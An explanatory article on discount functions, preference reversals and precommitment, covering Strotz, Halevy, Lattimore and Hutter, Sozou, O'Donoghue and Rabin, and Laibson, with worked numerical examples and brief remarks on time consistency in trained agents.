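# Hyperbolic discounting, preference reversals and precommitment

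## Discount curves and changes of mind

Hyperbolic discounting is the theory that a reward loses value steeply over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that. It is used to explain why people plan to wait for something better and then take something worse when they can have it immediately. Read and van Leeuwen found this pattern with snacks in 1998. They asked people to choose a snack to be delivered in a week, from two healthy ones (apples and bananas) and four unhealthy ones, including chocolate bars. A week later, they unexpectedly let the same people choose again. Ericson and Laibson (2018) report in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the field, that among those who made both choices after lunch, and so were presumably full, 26% picked an unhealthy snack in advance and 70% picked one on the day. Among those who chose in the late afternoon, the share rose from 78% to 92%,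 though it had less room to rise.

The snack figures are good evidence that plans reverse as time passes. Whether discount curves are hyperbolic and whether people want to bind themselves are separate questions. The figures don't determine the shape of anyone's discount curve, or show whether anyone would have wanted precommitment, meaning some way to rule out the chocolate a week ahead.

The same questions arise for a trained agent, an artificial system that has learned from examples or rewards how to choose actions. People who give such an agent a task lasting weeks need to know whether it will follow its initial plan when a quicker payoff becomes available.

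### Three discount functions

A discount function gives a reward a weight based on how far in the future it is. The reward's value today is its size multiplied by that weight. Most of the economic models discount satisfaction rather than cash, since a person can bank a payment on Friday and enjoy it in March. The numbers below are best read as amounts of satisfaction.

Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion of value for every unit of delay:

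V = A × e^(−kD)

Here A is the amount, D the delay, k the steepness and V the value today. With k = 0.1 per day, each day of waiting removes about 9.5% of the remaining value, whether that day is tomorrow or next year. Economists often write the same formula as A × δ^D, where δ is just below 1.

Paul Samuelson brought this form into economics in 1937, in a five-page article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". He wanted to measure the satisfaction that people get from income by inferring it from how they spread their spending over time. That required a rule for weighing later satisfaction against earlier, and he assumed a constant rate "for simplicity". Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the famous theory of choice over time was a side product of this measuring exercise. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that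 people maximise a discounted sum of this kind, and he disavowed any link between the utility in his model and welfare. He also noticed that a person who discounts at a constant rate keeps to the original plan, even when reconsidering it at every moment.

Economists adopted the model almost at once, before anyone had tested it, both as a standard for public policy and as a description of behaviour. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes the model's success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest.

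Hyperbolic discounting replaces the exponential with a fraction:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Frederick and colleagues trace this version to the psychologists Richard Herrnstein (1981) and James Mazur (1987). George Ainslie had earlier suggested 1/D, the reciprocal of the delay, but this makes an immediate reward infinitely valuable. Adding 1 to the denominator removes that problem, so a reward with no delay is worth exactly its amount. The hyperbola is distinctive because its rate of decline, k/(1 + kD), shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 0.1 per day, value falls at a rate of 10% a day at zero delay and 2.5% a day at a delay of thirty days.

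The quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, form is a compromise that economists find easier to work with. An immediate reward keeps its full value. Any later one is worth

V = A × β × δ^D

with D counted in whole periods. Beta is a one-off reduction for everything that is not immediate, and a beta below 1 is present bias. If beta equals 1 the formula is ordinary exponential discounting again. Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of its descendants, and David Laibson later applied it to one person's present and future. In typical estimates, according to Ericson and Laibson, beta is well below 1 and delta close to it, so that nearly all the discounting happens between now and the next period.

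The formula also applies to unpleasant things. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine a choice between seven hours of disagreeable work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of April 1 most people would be inclined to put the work off. They appeal to the reader's experience here and collected no data. If delta is 1, beta shrinks both amounts of work equally in February, so seven hours is still preferable to eight. On April 1 the seven hours count in full while the eight count as 8β, so anyone with a beta below 7/8 postpones, which requires only a modest present bias.

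### Sixty now or a hundred in ten days

The standard choice in this field is between a smaller-sooner reward and a larger-later one. Suppose a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1 per day can have either 60 on some date or 100 ten days later.

Thirty days before the first date, the 60 is worth 60/(1 + 3) = 15. The 100 is forty days away and is worth 100/(1 + 4) = 20, so the chooser plans to wait. On the first date, the 60 is worth 60 and the 100, now ten days away, is worth 100/(1 + 1) = 50, so the chooser takes the 60. The two values cross five days before the first date, when 60/1.5 and 100/2.5 both equal 40.

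The preference reverses even though the rewards, the ten-day gap between them and what the chooser knows are all unchanged. Ten days is a small addition to a long wait, but it is the whole wait once the smaller reward is available immediately. The larger reward is worth 1.33 times as much to the chooser as the smaller one when the smaller one is thirty days away, and 0.83 times as much when the smaller one is available immediately.

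For an exponential chooser the same ratio is

(100 × e^(−k(D + 10))) / (60 × e^(−kD)) = (100/60) × e^(−10k)

The delay D to the first date cancels out, so the ratio is the same today, tomorrow and on the day itself, and the passing of time cannot change the preference. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) proved the general result, which the next section takes up.

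The table gives the value of the 60, then the 100, at four distances from the first date for the hyperbolic chooser and three others.

| Days before the first date | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | Exponential, k = 0.03 | Exponential, k = 0.1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 24.4 / 30.1 | 3.0 / 1.8 | 22.2 / 33.4 |
| 5 | 40.0 / 40.0 | 51.6 / 63.8 | 36.4 / 22.3 | 28.5 / 43.0 |
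| 1 | 54.5 / 47.6 | 58.2 / 71.9 | 54.3 / 33.3 | 29.7 / 44.8 |
| 0 | 60.0 / 50.0 | 60.0 / 74.1 | 60.0 / 36.8 | 60.0 / 45.2 |

The quasi-hyperbolic chooser also abandons the plan, but only on the day the earlier reward becomes available. One day before, both rewards are still in the future, so beta reduces them equally and waiting still looks clearly better. Cheung (2024) notes in *Time Preference* that the hyperbola predicts that some people give in before the earlier reward is available, whereas the beta-delta form predicts that they give in only when it is immediate. The formula doesn't define how soon counts as "immediate", so whoever applies it has to decide, and Ericson and Laibson list this among the open problems.

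The claim that exponential choosers never switch depends on a cancellation that works only if the same k applies to both rewards. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out that an exponential curve can produce the reversal if the smaller reward has a higher k than the larger. If k is 0.1 for the 60 and 0.06 for the 100, the chooser prefers the 100 thirty days before the 60 is due (9.1 against 3.0) and the 60 on the day itself (60 against 54.9). Frederick and colleagues report that most studies find people discount large amounts at a lower rate than small ones, so a switch between 60 and 100 is weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it looks.

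### Impatience is a different thing from inconsistency

The exponential chooser with k = 0.1 is the most impatient of the four. On the day, the 100 is worth less to this person than to any of the others, and thirty days ahead both rewards are worth almost nothing. This person never plans to wait, so never reverses such a plan. The exponential chooser with k = 0.03 plans to wait and does. Exponential choosers wait only if their discount rate is below about 5.1% a day, and their choice doesn't change merely because the date gets closer.

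Cheung argues that differences in patience predict who makes short-sighted choices in general, but not who will give in to temptation after resolving not to. Researchers who want to explain such lapses therefore need methods that can detect inconsistency.

Steepness plays another role in the hyperbolic case. Setting the two values equal and solving for D shows that the switch comes

10 × 60/(100 − 60) − 1/k = 15 − 1/k

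days before the first date. With k = 0.1 that is five days, and with k = 0.2 it is ten. However large k becomes, it never reaches fifteen, so even an extremely steep hyperbolic chooser will plan to wait if asked early enough. A shallow one behaves differently again. When k is below 1/15 the formula gives a negative number, which means that the switch never comes: with k = 0.05 the 100 is still worth 66.7 on the day, and the chooser holds out for it. So a kept plan is no proof of exponential discounting. It may only mean that this pair of rewards was not the one to expose the curve.

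### Static and dynamic reversals

Researchers can look for a switch in two ways, which the literature has often failed to distinguish. An experimenter can ask people in one sitting whether they would rather have $100 now or $110 tomorrow, and whether they would rather have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31. Someone who takes the $100 in the first case and the $110 in the second shows a static reversal, meaning that their choice changes when the experimenter adds the same delay to both options. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask only about days 30 and 31, then ask about the same two dates again on day 30. A different answer the second time is a dynamic reversal. The reversals in the snack study were dynamic, because the same people chose twice for the same day.

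Static tests are far cheaper to run, and most of the classic demonstrations used them. Frederick and colleagues note that researchers implicitly believed the people in those experiments would also have changed their minds if brought back a month later. That follows if the discount function stays the same from one date to the next, an assumption that can fail in both directions.

A chooser may have no preference for earlier rewards but fear that promised ones will fall through, perhaps because the promiser may go bankrupt, and not know how high that risk is. Ericson and Laibson describe several models of this kind. Under suitable starting beliefs, the chance that the promise survives D days is exactly 1/(1 + 0.1D), the hyperbola of the worked example. At one sitting, this chooser prefers 60 now to 100 in ten days, but 100 in forty days to 60 in thirty, which is a static reversal. If thirty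 days pass with the promise intact, the promiser looks more reliable, and the chance that the promise survives ten more days is (1/5)/(1/4), or 80%. The 100 is then worth 80, so the chooser waits as planned, even though the discount curve was hyperbolic.

In the opposite case, a person's preference reverses without hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts exponentially at 3% a day plans to wait for the 100. If something has raised that rate to 10% by the first date, the person takes the 60 instead, because the 100 is then worth only 36.8, as the table shows. Frederick and colleagues give a general version of this example, in which a person applies the same rate to every delay at any one date, but the rate changes between dates, so the choices are inconsistent.

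Even a dynamic reversal may not mean that the chooser's preferences changed. Ericson and Laibson point to models in which giving up a tempting option is itself unpleasant. A person in such a model wants the apple if the chocolate is unavailable, but wants the chocolate if it is available, because the effort of refusing it outweighs the value of the apple. She would describe her preferences this way both a week ahead and on the day. Her choices reverse between the two dates while her preferences stay the same, and she would still be glad if somebody removed the chocolate.

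## Which discounters keep their plans

The claim that only exponential discounters reliably keep their plans comes from Robert Strotz's 1955 paper. Strotz imagined someone with a fixed stock of a good to consume over a fixed period. He left out risk and assumed that the person's later tastes and means turn out as expected. He concluded that this person, if free to reconsider at any time, would generally not carry out the plan that looked best at the start.

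### Solving the same problem twice

At the start, the person gives each day's satisfaction a weight and looks for the plan with the largest weighted total. An extra unit adds little on a day that already has plenty, so the best plan spreads the stock out until an extra unit would add the same weighted satisfaction on every day. If it would add more on Tuesday than on Thursday, moving a unit from Thursday to Tuesday would improve the plan.

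Later, the person solves the problem again with what is left. The stock has shrunk as planned, and a given amount is as satisfying as before. But every remaining day is now closer, so the weights have changed.

Suppose a person has 770 units to consume over three days, and satisfaction grows with the logarithm of each day's consumption. The best plan then divides the stock in proportion to the days' discount weights. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day has weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and plans to consume 420, 210 and 140. On the second day 350 units remain, and the weights for the two days left are 1 and 1/2. The best division is now about 233 and 117, so the person consumes 23 units more that day than planned. An exponential discounter whose weights halve each day (1, 1/2, 1/4) plans to consume 440, 220 and 110. On the second day, the weights are again 1 and 1/2, and this person divides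 the remaining 330 units into 220 and 110, as planned.

Strotz compares the two solutions in the same way in his general proof. A person keeps the old plan only if any two of the remaining dates keep the same relative weight as they come closer. When weights depend only on delay, the weight must therefore fall at the same proportional rate at a delay of t as at t − τ, where τ is the time that has passed. This must hold for every t and τ, so the rate must be the same at all delays. The only discount function with that property is the exponential, δ^D. In Strotz's example, someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 faces the same decision in 1957 if the two years still have the same relative importance.

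Someone with any other discount function of this kind will change their plan on at least one choice, but not on every choice, as the hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.05 in the previous section showed.

The proof assumes that the weight given to a date depends on how far away it is, not on which date it is. Strotz's example is drinking champagne next September 26. The drinker may care about it more because the day is near or because it is his birthday. Only nearness changes as time passes, so only nearness can make him change his plan. Strotz therefore put nearness into the discount function and the birthday into the satisfaction the champagne gives. He thought people commonly overlooked the difference because it has no effect in a theory that holds the present date fixed.

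He saw nothing irrational in dropping an old plan, since it would be irrational to follow one only because it used to be the best. But he thought a rational person should also see the conflict coming. The next section covers his two strategies for doing so.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz's person discounts in the same way on every date, so a delay of one day counts for as much in June as it did in March. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, treated this as a separate assumption and distinguished three properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Take a choice between $100 and $110 a week later.

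- Stationarity rules out static reversals. A person who would wait a week for the extra $10 starting today would also wait from week four to week five, and the reverse.
- Time invariance compares answers about the same delays at different sittings. A person who would wait a week starting today would, if asked in week four, again wait a week starting then, and the reverse.
- Time consistency rules out dynamic reversals. A person who today prefers $110 in week five to $100 in week four still prefers it when week four arrives, and the same goes for the opposite preference.

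Any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. Suppose stationarity and invariance hold, and a person plans today to wait from week four to week five. By stationarity, they would also wait a week starting today. By invariance, they would make the same choice in week four, so they keep their plan and are consistent.

The other two proofs use the same steps. If stationarity and consistency hold, someone who would wait a week starting today also plans to wait from week four to week five, and sticks to that plan when week four comes. The person therefore makes the same choice in week four as today, which is invariance. If invariance and consistency hold, someone who would wait a week starting today would also wait a week if asked in week four. By consistency, the person already prefers today to wait from week four to week five, which is stationarity.

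It follows that nobody can fail exactly one of the three. The choosers from the previous section fall into four patterns:

| Chooser | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3% a day throughout | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic, same curve on every date | no | yes | no |
| Exponential, rate rising from 3% to 10% a day | yes | no | no |
| Doubtful about a promise, but learning | no | no | yes |

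Halevy notes that most of the literature had assumed invariance without saying so. Researchers who assume this will attribute every inconsistency to a failure of stationarity, and will miss people like the exponential discounter whose discount rate rises over time. He then tested stationarity, invariance and consistency on the same students.

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, reach a similar result for artificial agents by a different argument. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. Plans are consistent if the weights multiply, so that D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for any time u between s and t. The weights are time-invariant if they depend only on the delay t − s. Under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both properties. The multiplication rule matters to programmers because Bellman recursion, the standard way of training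 such agents, calculates the value of a plan from the value of its remainder.

Suppose a man whose birthday is September 26 prefers one glass of champagne that day to two on the 27th, but prefers two on the 28th to one on the 27th. Stationarity fails because adding a day to both options changes his choice. But he can hold both preferences all year without changing his mind about either pair of dates, so his preferences are still consistent.

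Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* gives an example that doesn't depend on a special date. Someone likes wine now and then but not every day. They had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and are certain to have some in nine days. They can reasonably want wine today but not in ten days. This violates stationarity, but when the tenth day comes they still don't want wine, so their earlier and later preferences agree.

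Schwarz uses the example to argue that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it can fail even when a person's basic tastes stay the same. On both dates, the wine drinker wants wine between dry days and doesn't want it the day after having some. Invariance fails only because it is defined over single dated rewards, without what comes before and after. Schwarz argues that if choices are instead between whole histories, including the past, invariance and consistency no longer imply stationarity. This is a reason for caution about static reversals with food and drink, where people's answers may depend on what else they expect to consume.

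### Weights that change as the agent ages

People may also become more far-sighted as they grow older, which violates time invariance but doesn't necessarily make them change their plans. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied an agent that acts in discrete steps and may use an entirely new list of weights at each one. They proved that its plans are stable in every environment if and only if the weights at each later step are the original weights for the remaining dates, all multiplied by the same positive number.

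Suppose that on day one an agent weights rewards on days one to four by 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. On day two it could weight the remaining days by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 without changing any plan, because each weight is double the original. If it used 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 instead, some plans would change, because a reward on day two would count for twice as much as the same reward on day three, rather than a third more.

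One half of the proof is immediate, since doubling every weight doubles the value of every plan and keeps them in the same order. For the other half, Lattimore and Hutter offer the agent a choice between a reward on one date and a reward on a later date, sized so that the original weights make them equal in value. A consistent agent must still value them equally at a later step, because otherwise a slight change to one of the rewards would produce a reversal. The ratio between the two dates' weights must therefore stay the same. Repeating the argument for neighbouring pairs of dates shows that every later weight is the original weight multiplied by the same number.

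Strotz's theorem follows as a special case. If weights depend only on delay, each delay, such as "tomorrow" or "the day after", has the same weight on every date. A single multiplier can then turn the old list into the new one only if each weight is the same fraction of the weight before it, which makes the list exponential. Strotz had already noted that the later weights must be a multiple of the earlier ones, but he let them depend only on delay. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, credits Stuart Burness with relaxing that restriction in 1976 by letting the weight depend on both the date of the plan and the date of the reward.

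Many non-exponential discounters are consistent once the weights can change with age. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, discuss an agent that gives a reward at age t a weight of t^(−β), with β above 1. If β is 2, a reward at age two gets a quarter of the weight of a reward at age one, but at age ten the agent doesn't reach the same drop until age twenty. At age a, a reward D steps away has a relative weight of 1/(1 + D/a)², which falls steeply at first and then slowly, much like a hyperbola. This curve flattens as the agent ages, at exactly the rate needed for the agent to keep its plans.

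An agent that ignores rewards after a cut-off date can be consistent or inconsistent, depending on whether the date moves. If it cares equally about every reward up to step 100, and not at all about later ones, it is consistent because the cut-off stays at step 100. An agent that always cares about only the current step and the next one is inconsistent, because at each step it starts to care about a later step that it previously ignored.

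Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent with the two-step horizon earns nothing because it keeps changing its plan. At each step the agent can either collect a reward, which ends its earnings, or move on and get nothing for now. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, 4/5 at the fourth, and so on. At the first step the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and moves on, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second step the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it moves on again. It does the same at every later step and never collects a reward.

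Agents with other discount functions do better here. At the start, an exponential agent with δ = 0.9 values the first four rewards at 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so it plans to collect the third and does. An agent that cares only about the first ten steps waits until the tenth and takes 10/11. Even a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 per step collects the reward it planned to at the start, which is the 3/4 at the third step, because it still prefers that reward at the second and third steps. This agent is inconsistent in Strotz's sense, but it doesn't change its plan for this sequence of rewards.

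Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have the same sort of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this seldom seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this. They also proved that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little, since its loss, judged by its original weights, is essentially no larger than the accumulated differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, but small changes at every step can add up, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case in which the loss comes close to this bound.

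### A hyperbolic curve without a reversal

The chooser in the previous section who doubted a promise had a hyperbolic discount curve but still waited as planned. The derivation behind that example starts from a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou, in which a chooser discounts a delayed reward only because it might be lost, for instance if another animal eats the stored food or a debtor defaults. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of loss per unit of time. If λ is constant and known, the reward survives a delay of t with probability e^(−λt), so the chooser discounts exponentially.

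Sozou's chooser knows that the hazard is constant but not how high it is. Suppose the chooser's belief about λ has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), an exponential distribution with mean k, in which low hazards are the most likely but high ones are possible. The weight on a reward at delay t is then the average of the survival probabilities:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

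This is the simple hyperbola, obtained by averaging exponentials. It flattens with delay because a high hazard would probably have destroyed the reward early. If the reward is still there on day 40, the hazard is probably low, and one more day adds little risk. Other beliefs about λ give other curves, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) plots several of them side by side. According to *Why wait?* (2026), a wide spread of possible hazards generally makes the discount rate fall with delay, and discounting becomes exponential as the spread shrinks to zero.

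Now let s periods pass with the reward still available. Its survival is evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, the chooser multiplies the density at each λ by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving that long, and rescales. The new belief is again an exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1 + ks) instead of k. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the same update for the gamma distributions, a wider family that includes this one. Putting the new mean into the hyperbola gives the weight on a reward a further t periods away:

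1 / (1 + kt/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks) / (1 + k(s + t))

The date of the reward, counted from the first sitting, is s + t, which stays fixed as time passes. Only the numerator changes, and it is the same for every reward, so the relative weight of any two dates stays the same. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition, with 1 + ks as the multiplier.

The table uses the earlier choice between 60 on day 30 and 100 on day 40, with k = 0.1. It compares one chooser who updates and another who applies the original hyperbola afresh each day. The value of the 60 comes first in each pair.

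| Days passed | Expected hazard after updating | Values with updating | Values without updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% a day | 15 / 20 | 15 / 20 |
| 10 | 5% a day | 30 / 40 | 20 / 25 |
| 20 | 3.3% a day | 45 / 60 | 30 / 33.3 |
| 30 | 2.5% a day | 60 / 80 | 60 / 50 |

With updating, the 100 is always worth a third more than the 60. Without it, the chooser reverses.

Halevy's 2005 paper contains a more general theorem. A chooser who updates by Bayes' rule is consistent exactly when any discounting for time itself is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk. Halevy illustrates this with two kinds of promise, those that people keep and those they don't. Suppose a fifth of promises are worthless, and the chooser has no preference for earlier money as such. Then $110 promised in a year is worth $88, and the chooser takes $100 now. If the two amounts are instead promised in ten and eleven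 years, the same doubt applies to both, making them worth $80 and $88, so the chooser prefers to wait. If the $100 is really there after ten years, the promise was good, so the $110 is worth its full amount and the chooser waits as planned.

He also tried to extend the explanation to the chooser's own death, where the hazard rises with age. People who don't know how frail they are may infer from surviving that they are robust, and if they learn fast enough, their expected hazard falls even as they age. If their beliefs about their frailty follow an exponential distribution, this requires their initial expected death rate to exceed the rate at which mortality grows with age. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, or grow by almost 9% a year, and few healthy young adults think their yearly risk of dying is that high, so the explanation is more plausible for broken promises than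 for death.

The updating is essential, and some kinds of uncertainty don't allow it. In 2001 Martin Weitzman applied the same kind of average to public investment, but over unknown discount rates instead of unknown hazards. Halevy reports Omar Azfar's observation that this version leads to inconsistent choices. A project's survival for another year is no evidence about the correct discount rate. A planner who averages over the same range of rates every year therefore applies the same hyperbola afresh each time, like the chooser in the table who doesn't update.

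Sozou's model is therefore a poor explanation of why people abandon their plans, as Dasgupta and Maskin pointed out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005). They noted that the literature uses "hyperbolic discounting" for both static and dynamic reversals, and that Sozou meant only the static kind. They also argued that someone in Sozou's model who has decided to do an unpleasant task early should become more resolved as the date approaches, because the expected hazard has fallen. But under the formula the person's resolve doesn't change, because the original comparison between the two dates already took into account what survival to the earlier one would reveal.

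In Dasgupta and Maskin's own model, by contrast, a choice can change without any inconsistency. A blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or by a blackberry bush, whose fruit is more nourishing but probably ripens later. Either might ripen early. As days pass and neither does, the chance of early ripening falls, which reduces the value of waiting for the blackberries more because they are more nourishing. The bird may therefore start at the blackberries, switch to the raspberries, and be better off for switching. A planner in its place could have planned the switch from the start. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that real inconsistency arises when an urge that evolved for such situations operates where rewards are timed differently.

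A hyperbolic curve measured at one sitting therefore does not prove dynamic inconsistency. On day 0, the two choosers in the table would give identical answers about these rewards at every delay and amount. An experimenter could distinguish them only by testing them again later. By day 30, the updating chooser's curve would be only a quarter as steep as before, while the other's would be unchanged.

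## How people can respond to their own inconsistency

Strotz opened his 1955 paper with a passage from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. If he begs for release, he tells them, "you must tighten and add to my bonds". He expects to change his mind, so he makes sure in advance that he won't be able to act on it.

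Strotz called binding one's own future behaviour the strategy of precommitment. His everyday examples included joining the army, saving through insurance policies with poor returns, and taking his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he would have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He didn't think precommitment was always prudent, since someone who borrows to pay for a spree also commits to future payments in exchange for pleasure now. He also noticed that people like their restrictions to start later. The US Army offered volunteers a furlough beginning on the day they enlisted, which he saw as a way to attract people who wanted the security of the army but didn't want to start immediately.

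People who can't bind themselves can use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they would actually follow. In the three-day example of the previous section, a hyperbolic discounter with 770 units planned to consume 420, 210 and 140, but on the second day consumed 233 instead of 210. If she foresees this overspending, saving becomes less rewarding, but she also expects to have less on the third day, which makes each unit saved for that day more valuable. With logarithmic satisfaction these effects cancel, so she consumes 420, 233 and 117, just as she would without foresight. Foresight does make her willing, on the first day, to give up about 3.4 of her 770 units to have the original proportions enforced.

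Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. His answer was that people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open. For example, a lock worth 3.4 units is a bad purchase for someone who may urgently need the money on day two.

Both strategies require foresight, which a naive chooser lacks. Laibson (2018) contrasts a naive smoker with a sophisticated one. The naive smoker is sure of quitting next week, despite having failed for years. The sophisticated one thinks, "I won't quit smoking next week, though I wish I would." A resolute chooser foresees the same temptation as the sophisticated one but carries out the original plan without precommitting.

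### Four Saturdays at the cinema

O'Donoghue and Rabin compared naive and sophisticated choosers who have the same preferences, with a beta of 1/2 and a delta of 1. In their example, a cinema shows a mediocre film (worth 3) on the first Saturday, a good one (5) on the second, a great one (8) on the third and a Johnny Depp film (13) on the fourth. Each chooser must spend one of these Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it.

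A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses only the mediocre film. The naive chooser compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like a loss of 2.5, and goes to the cinema. A week later she compares 5 with half of 8, and the week after that 8 with half of 13. She goes to the cinema each time, and on the last Saturday she has to write the report and miss the film she most wanted to see.

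The sophisticated chooser works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would put the report off, so if she doesn't write it on the second, she will miss the Depp film. On the second Saturday, missing that film feels like a loss of 6.5, which is more than the 5 she would lose by writing the report that day, so she will write it then. Knowing this, she can safely see the mediocre film on the first Saturday.

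Now suppose there is no report, and each chooser has a coupon for just one film. The time-consistent person waits for the Depp film. The naive chooser plans to do the same, but on the third Saturday prefers 8 now to half of 13. The sophisticated chooser knows she would give in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting would be worth half of 8 to her, so she would take the 5. On the first, waiting is worth half of 5, so she uses the coupon on the mediocre film.

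The table gives each film's value on the day and what each chooser thinks waiting is worth. A chooser writes the report if missing today's film is a smaller loss than they expect from waiting, and uses the coupon if today's film is worth more than they expect from waiting.

| Saturday | Film today | Report: cost of waiting, naive | Report: cost of waiting, sophisticated | Coupon: value of waiting, naive | Coupon: value of waiting, sophisticated |
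|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, act sooner than naive people, who don't, whether the cost or the reward of acting is immediate. They expect to choose badly later, so waiting looks less attractive to them. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that in their model a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive person with the same preferences. Acting sooner counteracts the delay that present bias causes when the cost is immediate. When the reward is immediate, present bias already makes people act too soon, and foresight makes this worse.

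Even a slight present bias can do a lot of damage. Suppose beta is 0.9 and a task is due within 21 weeks. The task takes 1 unit of effort in the first week and 10% more each week after that. Next week's effort always feels like 0.99 of today's, so the naive chooser waits until the deadline and has to put in 6.7 units. The sophisticated chooser does the task in the first week. If the task instead brings a reward that starts at 1 and grows at the same rate, the naive chooser waits until the twentieth week and collects 6.1, while the sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the deadline and takes the 1 immediately.

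But foresight can also help when rewards are immediate. A sophisticated person may take something smaller first to avoid a very tempting later option with an even larger delayed cost. When costs are immediate, she may act even earlier than someone with no present bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a paper would be better if written on Saturday or Sunday than on Friday night, but Sunday has the best sport on television. Someone with no present bias writes it on Saturday, while the sophisticated person writes it on Friday because she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. An observer who saw only that she finished early might conclude that she had no self-control problem.

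Most people are probably somewhere in between. Laibson describes partly naive choosers, who know that they will be present-biased but underestimate by how much. Partial awareness may not help. If the filmgoer's beta is 1/2 and she expects it to be 0.7 in future, she foresees more than half of her bias but still makes the same choices as the fully naive chooser, with both the report and the coupon.

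Naivety also means that a person who turns down a commitment device may still be inconsistent. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated coupon holder would commit to the Depp film if she could, since it is worth 6.5 to her then, compared with 3 for the mediocre one. The naive coupon holder sees no need to commit, because she believes she will wait anyway.

### Savings that are hard to reach

An ordinary investment could lock in the three-day discounter's plan. Suppose that at the end of day one she keeps 210 of her remaining 350 units in cash and puts 140 into an asset that takes a day to sell. On day two she would like to consume 233 units, but she has only 210 in cash and selling the asset would bring in nothing until day three, so she keeps to her original plan. This works only for money she already has. If 240 of the 770 units were wages arriving on day two, she could consume the full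 233.

Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) models lifetime saving using this mechanism. Consumers in the model have beta-delta preferences and foresee their own behaviour. They can hold a liquid asset or one that takes a period to sell or borrow against. Both pay the same return, so the only reason to hold the second is that they can't spend it immediately.

Each period's consumer leaves the next with limited cash, and the next spends all of it. Consumption therefore follows income, even for people with substantial savings. In one of Laibson's examples, income alternates predictably between high and low, and the consumer owns assets worth about three times annual income. A predictable 10% change in income goes with a change of about 4% in consumption. A standard exponential consumer with the same savings would smooth out these swings.

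In Laibson's long-run equilibrium, the amount of wealth doesn't depend on beta. Someone deciding how much to unlock for next period compares two future dates, and beta reduces the weight on both equally. A strongly present-biased population can therefore accumulate as much capital as an unbiased one, provided it can't get at the money quickly.

Instant credit removes that protection. Laibson calculated that with a beta of 0.6, the ability to borrow immediately against illiquid assets would reduce the capital stock from 3 times annual output to 2.7 and raise the real interest rate from 4% to 5.3%. The consumers in his model would need a one-off payment of 9% of a year's output to accept the change. With a beta of 0.8 the payment falls to 1.6%, and with a beta close enough to zero they would welcome instant credit, since they could spend almost everything at once. The calculation leaves out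 emergencies, when quick access to money is valuable.

Laibson suggested that this might help explain why Americans saved less after the mid-1980s. Personal saving averaged 7.3% of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3% over the following decade, while the share of families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989. The timing fits, but many other things changed too. More than two-thirds of American household assets were illiquid in 1994, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because people also buy houses to live in and pensions for the tax relief. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, compared his own model with the American asset market and concluded there was no strong evidence against consistent preferences. He argued that the prices of assets people can freely resell can't show whether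 their owners are inconsistent.

Laibson listed several problems with his own model. His consumers always spend more than they earn in wages, so the model doesn't explain where their wealth came from. They also empty their bank accounts every period, which many real people don't do. And he left out willpower and social commitments such as marriage and work.

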